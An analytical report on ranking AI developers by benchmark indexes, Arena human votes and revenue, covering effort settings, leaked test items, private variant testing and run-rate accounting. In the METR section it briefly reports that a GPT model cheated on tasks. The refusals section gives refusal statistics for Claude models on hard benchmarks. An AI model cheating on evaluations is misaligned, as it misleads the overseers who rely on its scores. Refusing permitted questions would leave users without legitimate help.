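One model's score varies by 14 points depending on its setting, almost five times the gap between first and second place in November. At the default setting, it scores 52. Raising the setting from extra high to max adds two points and doubles the time per task.

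First place in November depended on this setting. Zvi points out that the top models all tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 is turned down one step from max. He thinks the lower setting is more reasonable, and for most purposes he is probably right. But the maximum seems like the right setting for measuring who has the most capable model, as long as every developer's model is allowed to spend as much.

Models with the same score can cost different amounts to run. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, mostly because Fable 5.1 generated almost three times as much text. A buyer with a limit of $5 per task would have ranked Astra clearly ahead of Fable 5.1 at full effort.

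Artificial Analysis compares models on both score and cost using a cost frontier, the set of models for which no cheaper model scores at least as high. In mid-November most of the models on the frontier were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller of OpenAI's two new models, matched the original Astra's 57 points at about 15% of the cost per task. Anthropic therefore had the highest score that week, while OpenAI led at most budgets.

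In the September tie, Fable 5.1 was presumably ahead by a fraction of a point that rounding hid. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, it counted Fable 5.1 at max effort among the models on the frontier. Because Fable 5.1 costs more than twice as much as the model it tied with, it could be on the frontier only if it scored higher.

### Developers' own tables

The results developers publish at launch don't always favor their own models. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both published results for the same models on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

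| Model | Artificial Analysis | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 37.3% |

The order is the same in both columns. OpenAI leads Fable 5.1 by seven points in the independent run but by only two in its own table, although a skeptic would expect the company to report the larger lead. On AutomationBench, the two sources give almost the same share of workflows that each model finishes without breaking a rule, about 41% for Astra and 32% for Fable 5.1.

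The scoring rule matters more there than who ran the test. The Intelligence Index uses a version that gives partial credit for unfinished workflows, where Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 69% to 60%. If only complete workflows count, Astra leads by 41% to 18% in OpenAI's table. The stricter rule is closer to what an office needs, since a half-finished workflow still takes someone's time.

OpenAI had more latitude in choosing the prompts and which rows to include. On FrontierCode 1.1, it gave Astra extra instructions, including to avoid needless test files and follow the conventions of the code it was changing. These instructions should help because FrontierCode rewards changes that a maintainer would accept, although OpenAI says it did not tune the prompt for the test. Astra still scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the main set, at 53.3%, yet OpenAI calls it the best model for software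 engineering to date in the text above the table.

Which model appears to lead a field such as science can depend on which benchmark results a launch page includes. By OpenAI's figures, Astra beats Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where it scored 97.6% against 87.8%. Fable 5.1 leads by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard academic questions, when both models may use tools. To its credit, OpenAI published all three comparisons, but several other rows in its table have no score for Fable 5.1, which had come out only two days earlier.

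### Refused, faulty and leaked questions

Anthropic's Fable models refuse some requests for safety reasons, so testers have to decide how to score refusals. Artificial Analysis uses Anthropic's default arrangement, in which an older Claude model answers the flagged requests. The older model wrote about 4% of the text in Fable 5.1's run. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked at or near the top under this arrangement but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam.

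Counting the substitute answers is fair for measuring what Anthropic sells, since customers get them too, but less fair for measuring what the flagship can do alone. Scoring refusals as failures means a safety measure lowers a model's rank, which matters for any later comparison between rank and caution.

Some tests have faulty questions or grading. Artificial Analysis found errors in the answer key of AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents, and a time limit in the programming test SciCode that failed slow but correct code. In August it replaced three grader models with a better one. Most scores moved by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points, nearly as much as Fable 5.2's lead in November.

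Leaked questions are harder to correct for, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Audits have found flawed or leaked items in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely cited tests in which models fix faults in real software. Flawed items can mark a correct fix as wrong, which lowers the maximum score models can reach, while leaked items raise the scores of models trained on them.

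OpenAI has a rough measure of how large the effect might be. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that these vulnerabilities might have been in the models' training data, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra's training data ended in April. On the new version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

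The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. But the two models scored fairly close together on the old test, while Astra succeeds seven times as often on the new one, so the familiar questions had hidden a large difference between them. No Claude model has a published score on the new test, so it is unknown whether OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would be wider or narrower there.

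### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures capability in hours. It has a model attempt tasks that skilled people have timed themselves on, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Hours are easier to interpret than index points. But to locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that are too long for the model as well as tasks it can do. It has too few long tasks for the best models, so their estimates depend on a handful of results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. Because the range for a single model is so wide, the time horizon can't currently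 be used to tell which developer is ahead.

### Differences that survive

A one-point lead on the index doesn't survive any of these choices. Artificial Analysis itself described Claude Opus 5 at 61 and Fable 5 at 60 as "effectively tied" in July. Simple sampling error supports this. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and if they are a random sample of possible research tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of up to six percentage points. At a weight of 15% that is almost a full index point from one test out of nine. (Two models face the same tasks, so the error in the difference between them is usually smaller than for two separate samples.)

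The order of Anthropic and OpenAI also depends on how the index is built and how the models are run. Anthropic has the better record on peak score, since it was first or within a point of first on every version of the index from June to November. But new tests and weights cut its lead over OpenAI's best model from almost five points to zero within a week, and a lower effort setting or a cost limit is enough to erase its three-point lead in November.

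Lower rankings changed quickly, partly because of new models. Moonshot ranked third in mid-July, when Artificial Analysis counted six developers within nine points of one another, but Meta had replaced it by early September. Google's rise from seventh to first that autumn came with much better models, so it wasn't just a result of which tests were chosen. But the difference between third and sixth place among these developers in a given month means little.

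The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones both before and after the index moved to version 5 in October, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. It grew from three points to 12 with the move. Open-weight models may have been trained more heavily for public tests, as Epoch AI suspects, or they may be weaker at the long research and coding tasks that version 5 added. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

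Leads in particular kinds of work are more consistent across testers and model generations than overall rank. Astra leads Fable 5.1 at terminal tasks in both OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis' runs. OpenAI kept its lead on Terminal-Bench-Science in the next generation, when GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the independent run. Anthropic kept its lead on very hard academic questions, with Fable 5.1 first on Humanity's Last Exam and Fable 5.2 first on its successor, HLE-Diamond.

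## Arena rankings based on human votes

A benchmark needs a correct answer or a grader, but many chatbot requests, such as writing a wedding speech, have neither. On Arena, the person who made the request judges the responses.

### From a vote to a score

On Arena, two randomly chosen models answer a user's prompt side by side. The user picks the better answer or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users can also compare two models they choose by name, but Arena doesn't count those votes.

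Arena also discards some of the anonymous votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists filters for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, prompts that many people repeat, and users with odd voting patterns. Since May 2026 the ranking has included votes from ordinary chats with a single model, a tenth of which Arena turns into battles between two random models. Arena found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the earlier replies in the chat. It now estimates both effects and subtracts them.

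The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. On Arena's scale it reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B)/400))

Arena fits all the scores together so that the predicted results match the actual votes as closely as possible. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one, and two models' scores can be compared even if users never voted on them head to head. Leaving ties aside, users should prefer a model 50% of the time over one with the same score, 64% of the time over one 100 points lower, and 91% of the time over one 400 points lower.

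In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1527 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1488. For this 39-point gap, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), so users would prefer Carbon in about 56% of comparisons between the two. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scale's starting point is arbitrary. Moving it would change a percentage lead, such as the 2.7% that Stanford University's AI Index reported for American over Chinese models, without changing how often users would prefer either model.

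### The text ranking in November 2026

The table shows the text ranking from IT之家 for 23–29 November. The last column applies the formula to each model's distance from Carbon.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Users prefer Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52% |
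| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 54% |
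| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 ±4 | 45,111 | 56% |
| 26 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 1484 ±4 | 41,147 | 56% |
| 27 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1483 ±8 | 7,378 | 56% |

Arena (2026) gives the same scores for the top ten on its own page, dated 22 November. Its top 15 adds models from Google, Meta and Anthropic but still has none from OpenAI, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been in the text ranking since 11 September.

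Next to each rank, Arena reports a "rank spread", the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and overlaps those of the next three models, so Carbon could rank anywhere from first to fourth. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the errors are independent, there is about an 89% chance that Carbon is really ahead of Argon. Its lead over Kimi K3 is small but almost certainly real, since it is about seven times the standard error.

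Carbon's first place is based on few votes. IT之家 (2026) listed it with 4,273 in the ranking for 9–15 November, and its count has fallen slightly in the two weeks since, possibly because Arena's filters can remove old votes. Argon gained about 8,000 votes over the same period. Carbon apparently stopped appearing in battles soon after Arena listed it, so its confidence interval will not narrow until it returns.

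A score can also move a lot in a model's first weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the front-end ranking, which covers the visible part of websites, with 1838 points from 1,215 votes. That put it 23 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, and IT之家 described the lead as clear. Two weeks and about 900 votes later, the lead had shrunk to two points.

### Web pages and agent work

For the front-end ranking, users compare two finished web pages and don't have to read code, as the software developer and blogger Willison described in *WebDev Arena*. The order of developers is quite different in this ranking, and it changes again in the agent ranking. The next table shows each developer's best model in late November.

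| Developer | Text | Front-end | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4th | Gemini 4 Neon, 3rd |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, 4th | outside the top 10 | outside the top 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 5th | Claude Fable 5.2, 1st | Claude Fable 5.2, 1st |
| OpenAI | outside the top 15 | GPT-6 Astra, 6th | GPT-6 Astra, 6th |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 22nd | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 17th | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24th |
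| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 26th | Qwen4 Max, 9th | Qwen4 Max, 18th |

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has 1822 points in the front-end ranking and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max has 1752, so users would be expected to prefer Fable 5.2 to Qwen4 Max about 60% of the time. Qwen4 Max is only 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is well within the margin of error. Going by these votes, a Chinese developer was level with OpenAI at building web pages, and Anthropic was clearly ahead of both.

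Users tell models apart more easily by their web pages than by their chat answers. By the formula, the first-placed model should beat the 30th about 74% of the time in the front-end ranking and only 56% of the time in the text ranking. Users can easily see when a button doesn't work, but two competent replies to an everyday question may differ mainly in tone.

The agent ranking is based on long tasks that users give to models, rather than on head-to-head votes. Arena records what happens, including whether the user confirms success, praises the work, complains, or has to correct the model. It then estimates how much the choice of model improves these results, separately from the effect of the tools and other components, and publishes the estimate as a "net improvement". Fable 5.2 led with 27.4% (±3), followed by Opus 5.5 with 19.1% and Gemini 4 Neon with 18.3%. Qwen4 Max had 7.3%.

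Much of Fable 5.2's lead comes from users' reactions. It scored 69% on praise against complaints, compared with 41% for Opus 5.5, but the two were close on confirmed success, at 23% and 19%, each with an error of more than three points. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a sub-ranking for programming, shows a similar pattern. Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, but the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on task completion. A typical coding task cost $33 and took an hour with Fable 5.2, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes with Opus 5.5.

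These results depend on Arena's definitions, two of which changed this autumn. Arena's old measure of steerability gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. A measure of how models recover from failed commands had the same flaw. When Arena corrected the recovery measure in October, many models' scores shifted.

### What voters can judge

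A user can usually tell whether an answer is clear, follows the instructions and has the right tone. An expert will also notice mistakes in their own field. Few people will check a citation or work through a proof before they vote, so a wrong answer that sounds confident can win. Arena recognises the problem and in July 2026 launched a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference.

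Most prompts are also too easy to show which of the best models is better. If two models answer a simple question correctly, voters pick the answer that is nicer to read. In November 2025 Arena set up an "Expert" category for the most demanding prompts, and only 5.5% of all prompts qualified.

That may be why the text ranking is slow to reflect progress. Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena listed in February 2026, has 1503 points, one more than Fable 5.2, which came out nine months later and leads the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat every earlier model on the ECI, but at its "High" setting it is 108th in Arena's text ranking, behind a March 2025 version of GPT-4o in 101st place.

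The older model may be better for someone who wants help with an email, so people who vote for it aren't necessarily mistaken. But that kind of lead has little to do with the frontier. Arena describes the text ranking as showing which model is best at "everyday chat".

Voters also reward length and formatting. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. A developer could exploit this by training its model to write more lists. Arena's countermeasure is style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

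P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B + *b* × *d*)/400))

Here *d* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *b* is the number of points each unit of extra length is worth. Headings, lists and bold text have their own terms. Arena estimates these point values and the models' scores together from the votes, which is possible because a model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answer is longer, the fit attributes those wins to length and gives the models lower scores.

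Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and usually writes longer answers. The plain formula would give A a lead of 70 points. If the extra length is worth 30 points, A's adjusted lead is 40, and it should win about 56% of the time when both answers are equally long. If Arena still applies style control to the text ranking by default, the 56% for Carbon over Kimi K3 is likewise a prediction for answers of similar style.

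Style control adjusts only for the features Arena counts, so a model that flatters users or sounds more cheerful keeps any advantage that brings. It may also overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they contain more information. The same correction does not suit every task. In August 2025, Arena turned style control off for its search ranking after finding that style affects votes differently there.

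### Private tests of many variants

The best-known criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), concerns what happens before a model appears in the ranking. The researchers combined data on two million battles with the ranking's history from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also scraped 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, which included anonymous models under test, and recorded those models' answers about their identity. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and said they had started the study because Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

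"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. The small developer Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer saw the scores of all its variants and could release whichever it liked, while the other scores stayed private.

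Publishing only the highest score among several variants raises the published score even if the variants are all equally good. Each variant's measured score contains some random error, and the developer picks the one whose error happened to raise its score the most. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants is expected to score about two standard errors too high.

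At the precision of the November ranking, a model with about 4,000 votes has a standard error of roughly five points, so the winner of 27 would score about ten points too high. With 1,000 votes, the fewest that Arena accepts, the standard error doubles and the excess is about 20 points, which is the gap between first and fifth place in the text ranking.

The error shrinks once the model is public, because the new votes played no part in the selection. If a score based on 4,000 votes is ten points too high, the excess falls to five points after 4,000 new votes and to one point after 36,000.

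Real variants differ, however, which makes the effect larger. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200, and testing 20 of them raised the expected best score by about 50 points. (The paper's summary of the same simulation gives 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with this result.) The gain depends on the spread of the variants' scores. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the sampling error for a model with thousands of votes.

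The researchers then tried this on the real site, submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The second result suggests that real variants can differ by far more than a few points, but one pair with intervals of 18 to 29 points on each side is weak evidence for any particular spread.

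Their other complaint is that some developers get far more Arena data than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all battles, while no Reka model ever exceeded 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. A developer that runs its model through its own API sees every prompt Arena sends it, but one whose model runs on someone else's servers must rely on public data or ask for up to a fifth of the data on its models.

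Prompts from Arena show developers what its users ask. Singh and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data had little benefit on other tasks. A developer with more Arena data could therefore climb the ranking without making its model much more capable in general.

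### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked on Arena was not the one people could download, as Willison recounts. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta had 27 private variants and made one of them public, which ranked second. Arena apologised, half-heartedly in Willison's view.

In November 2026 the downloadable Maverick ranked 260th of 427 models, below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before Maverick. The experimental version appears in a sample ranking in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code, just below a preview of xAI's Grok 3 and just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two models ranked 158th and 161st in November 2026. If the sample used comparable settings, the experimental Maverick would have ranked about a hundred places above the downloadable one.

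The gap is too large to be random error. The experimental version must have suited Arena's voters much better, and Meta evidently wanted its customers to have a different model. Anyone who took the early April ranking as evidence that Meta had caught up with the leaders was judging the company by a model they couldn't use.

### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many private variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had published rules a year earlier that let developers test models anonymously, learn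 the results in private and withdraw a model.

This only partly answers the claim of secrecy. In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had left this unclear. Developers who didn't know they could test several variants would not have benefited from the option.

Arena's and the paper's figures for the share of open models are close when both include open-weight models. Arena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% because its own count was 40.9%. The paper's figure, now 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

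Arena responded to the experiment with identical models by saying that the confidence intervals overlap. It quoted scores of 1069 (±27) and 1054 (+18/−22), slightly different from those in the paper, and concluded that there was no evidence of a real difference between the models. That is correct, but it does not address what the experiment tested. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice to see how much a developer could gain by chance, and chance produces gaps within the margin of error. By publishing only the higher score, Cohere would have gained 17 points and four places without improving its model.

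Arena's stronger argument is about the size of the gain from testing many variants. It pointed out that the spread in the paper's simulation was arbitrary and determined the result. Its own analysis found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades to zero as new votes arrive. Sampling error alone would give a similar advantage. The top score among 50 equally good variants is expected to be 2.2 standard errors too high, or about 14 points at the precision of the November ranking.

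The two sides disagree mainly about how much real variants differ. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds only if "better" on Arena means better in general. A variant that wins because voters like its style will keep its lead no matter how many new votes come in. Llama 4 is a counterexample to Arena's view, at least if Meta chose the version it released because it was better for other purposes.

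Arena's objection to the training experiment was stronger. ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so a doubled win rate there doesn't mean a doubled win rate among human voters. Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation was measured before anyone trained a model to do well on ArenaHard. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models in more battles to make the site more pleasant to use. That is reasonable for a website, but it also gives the leading developers more data.

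Willison was disappointed with the reply. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, but a developer that releases its highest-scoring variant still gets its highest score published. Willison asked for a note beside each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tested and their scores.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena has since tightened its rules, mostly to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 incident. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in force in late October 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must then release the model within two weeks, and Arena removes it from the ranking if the two versions differ.

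Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. Arena originally planned to use the label only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models, but Arena no longer states how many votes are enough.

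In July 2025 Arena began to give each battle less weight the more often its models appear. This should stop developers from gaining points through exposure alone, but it does not reduce the extra data they get from it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended after finding that 205 models had quietly dropped out of the battles while only 47 were officially marked as retired. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned showing new and leading models more often, but the October version refers only to adjustments for ranking integrity and user experience.

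Arena still allows the practice at the centre of the dispute. Developers may test several variants and receive the results privately, with no fixed limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena has a commercial reason to keep developers happy, since it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Arena says it has also raised $150 million from investors.

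Outsiders therefore can't tell how many variants Meta tested privately before it took fourth place in November 2026. Muse Wonder's score is based on more than 17,000 votes, so it would include very little of any boost a variant got by chance in private testing. But if Meta chose the variant that best suited Arena's voters, the score would still include all of that advantage.

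## Revenue as a measure of leadership

Unlike Arena's voters, customers pay for the models they choose. Anthropic led OpenAI by revenue from July to September 2026, with about $17 billion compared with about $10 billion. A year earlier, OpenAI's revenue had been more than twice Anthropic's. Figures in headlines are often much larger for both companies because they are annualized run rates.

### Run rates and booked revenue

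Booked revenue is the money a company has earned in a period by delivering its service, while a run rate scales recent sales up to a year. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column that cites an unnamed source on how Anthropic calculates its run rate. The company reportedly multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies one month of subscription sales by 12, and adds the results. For example, $4 billion of usage-based sales in 28 days and $1 billion of subscription sales in a month would give a run rate of 13 × $4 billion + 12 × $1 billion = $64 billion.

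When a company grows fast, its run rate at the end of a year is far above the revenue it booked during that year. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion in 2025. If it had grown by the same percentage every day, it would have stood at 9^*t* billion dollars after a fraction *t* of the year. Booked revenue is the area under that curve over the whole year:

(9 − 1) / ln 9 = 8 / 2.197 ≈ $3.6 billion

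That is only 40% of the run rate at the end of the year.

Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, so the assumption of steady percentage growth is a little off. Revenue would have been $5 billion if the run rate had risen by the same dollar amount every day, so the real path lay between the two. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), which leaves about $2.0 billion for the fourth. Steady percentage growth would have given $1.0 billion and $1.7 billion for those quarters, so more of the growth came early in the year than that assumption implies.

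### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

The best evidence on any developer's revenue is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, added third-quarter results a week later, and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI filed a prospectus confidentially in June but has postponed its listing until 2027, so its figures still come from leaks and unnamed sources.

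Anthropic booked $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to the audited accounts in its filing. The table continues from 2025.

| Period | Anthropic | Type of source | OpenAI | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6bn | Audited filing | $13.1bn | Audited accounts, leaked |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4bn | Filing | about $3.4bn | Calculated from an unnamed source |
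| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | Filing | about $5.4bn | Estimate |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | Filing | about $6.7bn | Calculated from an unnamed source |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | Filing | $10bn | Unnamed source |
| Latest run rate | $65bn (end of July) | Press report | $50bn (September) | Press report |

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its latest quarterly figure comes from a person who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, this person said that revenue had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and nearly threefold in a year, which gives the two calculated figures. The $5.4 billion for early 2026 assumes steady percentage growth between them. (Interim figures in a filing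 like Anthropic's are usually unaudited, so they are slightly less reliable than the annual ones.)

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but the two are much closer over a longer period. From the start of 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic booked about $38 billion and OpenAI about $35 billion.

Run rates have the advantage of being more recent than quarterly revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. At that pace, Anthropic made about $5.5 billion in July and the remaining $11.4 billion of its quarterly revenue in August and September, or about $68 billion a year. If both figures count the same sales, Anthropic's revenue hardly grew after July, although its total for the quarter was 47% higher than in the previous one. OpenAI's September run rate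 of $50 billion was about 25% above its average pace for the quarter. Anthropic was still ahead in September, but by a smaller margin than over the quarter as a whole.

### Which accounting differences change the order

A calculation error made OpenAI appear to lead in revenue for nine days in 2026. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, which would have exceeded Anthropic's last reported run rate. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion.

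Business Today explains how the higher figure arose. Investors had estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue in August at $40 billion, using Anthropic's method. OpenAI then told them that revenue had grown by 70%, so they multiplied $40 billion by 1.7 to get nearly $70 billion. But OpenAI calculates annualised revenue differently. If the 70% was right, OpenAI's own starting figure must have been about $29 billion. Starting $11 billion too high made the investors' result almost $20 billion too high, which was enough to reverse the order of the two companies.

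Annual recurring revenue also differs from run rate, although journalists often use the terms interchangeably. Strictly, recurring revenue covers only committed subscriptions and contracts, while a run rate also includes pay-as-you-go sales, which can stop at any time. Most of Anthropic's revenue is pay-as-you-go, and the company expects in its filing that these sales will remain "the substantial majority" of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

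OpenAI may well earn the most from subscriptions. It has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If they paid $15 a month on average (an assumption, since OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown), they would bring in $4.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic would need to earn 27% of its revenue from subscriptions to match that, which is hard to reconcile with a "substantial majority" of its revenue coming from usage.

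Strict recurring revenue isn't obviously the better measure, though. A company that gives Claude more work every month is a loyal customer in practice, even if it has never signed an annual contract. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much with Anthropic in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

How developers record sales through cloud partners has attracted more attention, but it affects the ranking less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts these sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $30, a developer that books the sale gross records $100 of revenue and $30 of costs, while one that books it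 net records $70 of revenue.

The right method depends on whether the developer is the principal, which provides the service to the customer, or an agent, which arranges the sale for someone else. Before Anthropic's IPO filing became public, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to examine this closely (*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic books its cloud sales gross.

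Anthropic's figures can be roughly converted to net revenue. Its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. All its sales, marketing and partnership costs came to only $120 million in the first half of 2025, so the partner fees a year later must have been between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion, or about 17% of revenue. Subtracting 17% from the third quarter's $17.0 billion leaves $14.1 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. The fees would have to reach 41% of Anthropic's revenue for the two companies to be equal.

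The gap could also be narrower if OpenAI books some partner sales net, because its $10 billion would then understate what its customers paid. But for the two companies to be equal on a gross basis, partners would have to be keeping another $7 billion a quarter, which seems far too much. So Anthropic leads in total revenue whether sales are counted gross or net, but it doesn't lead if only subscriptions are counted.

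### Developers inside larger companies

Revenue works reasonably well for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic because both mainly sell AI. It works badly for the rest.

xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and some of its income has nothing to do with how good Grok is. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a contract, disclosed in a SpaceX filing, under which Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's computing capacity. That comes to $15 billion a year. Anyone who counted it as AI revenue would move xAI up the ranking because a competitor needed its data centres.

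Google has the same problem on a larger scale. Its cloud business earns fees when customers buy Claude, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Google's cloud revenue can therefore rise because Anthropic's models are doing well. Gemini's contribution to Google's search engine is even harder to isolate, because the money comes from advertisers. It depends on how much advertising revenue Google would lose if search ran without Gemini, which can't be calculated from sales data. The same is true of Meta, which can use its Muse models to keep people in its apps without charging them for answers.

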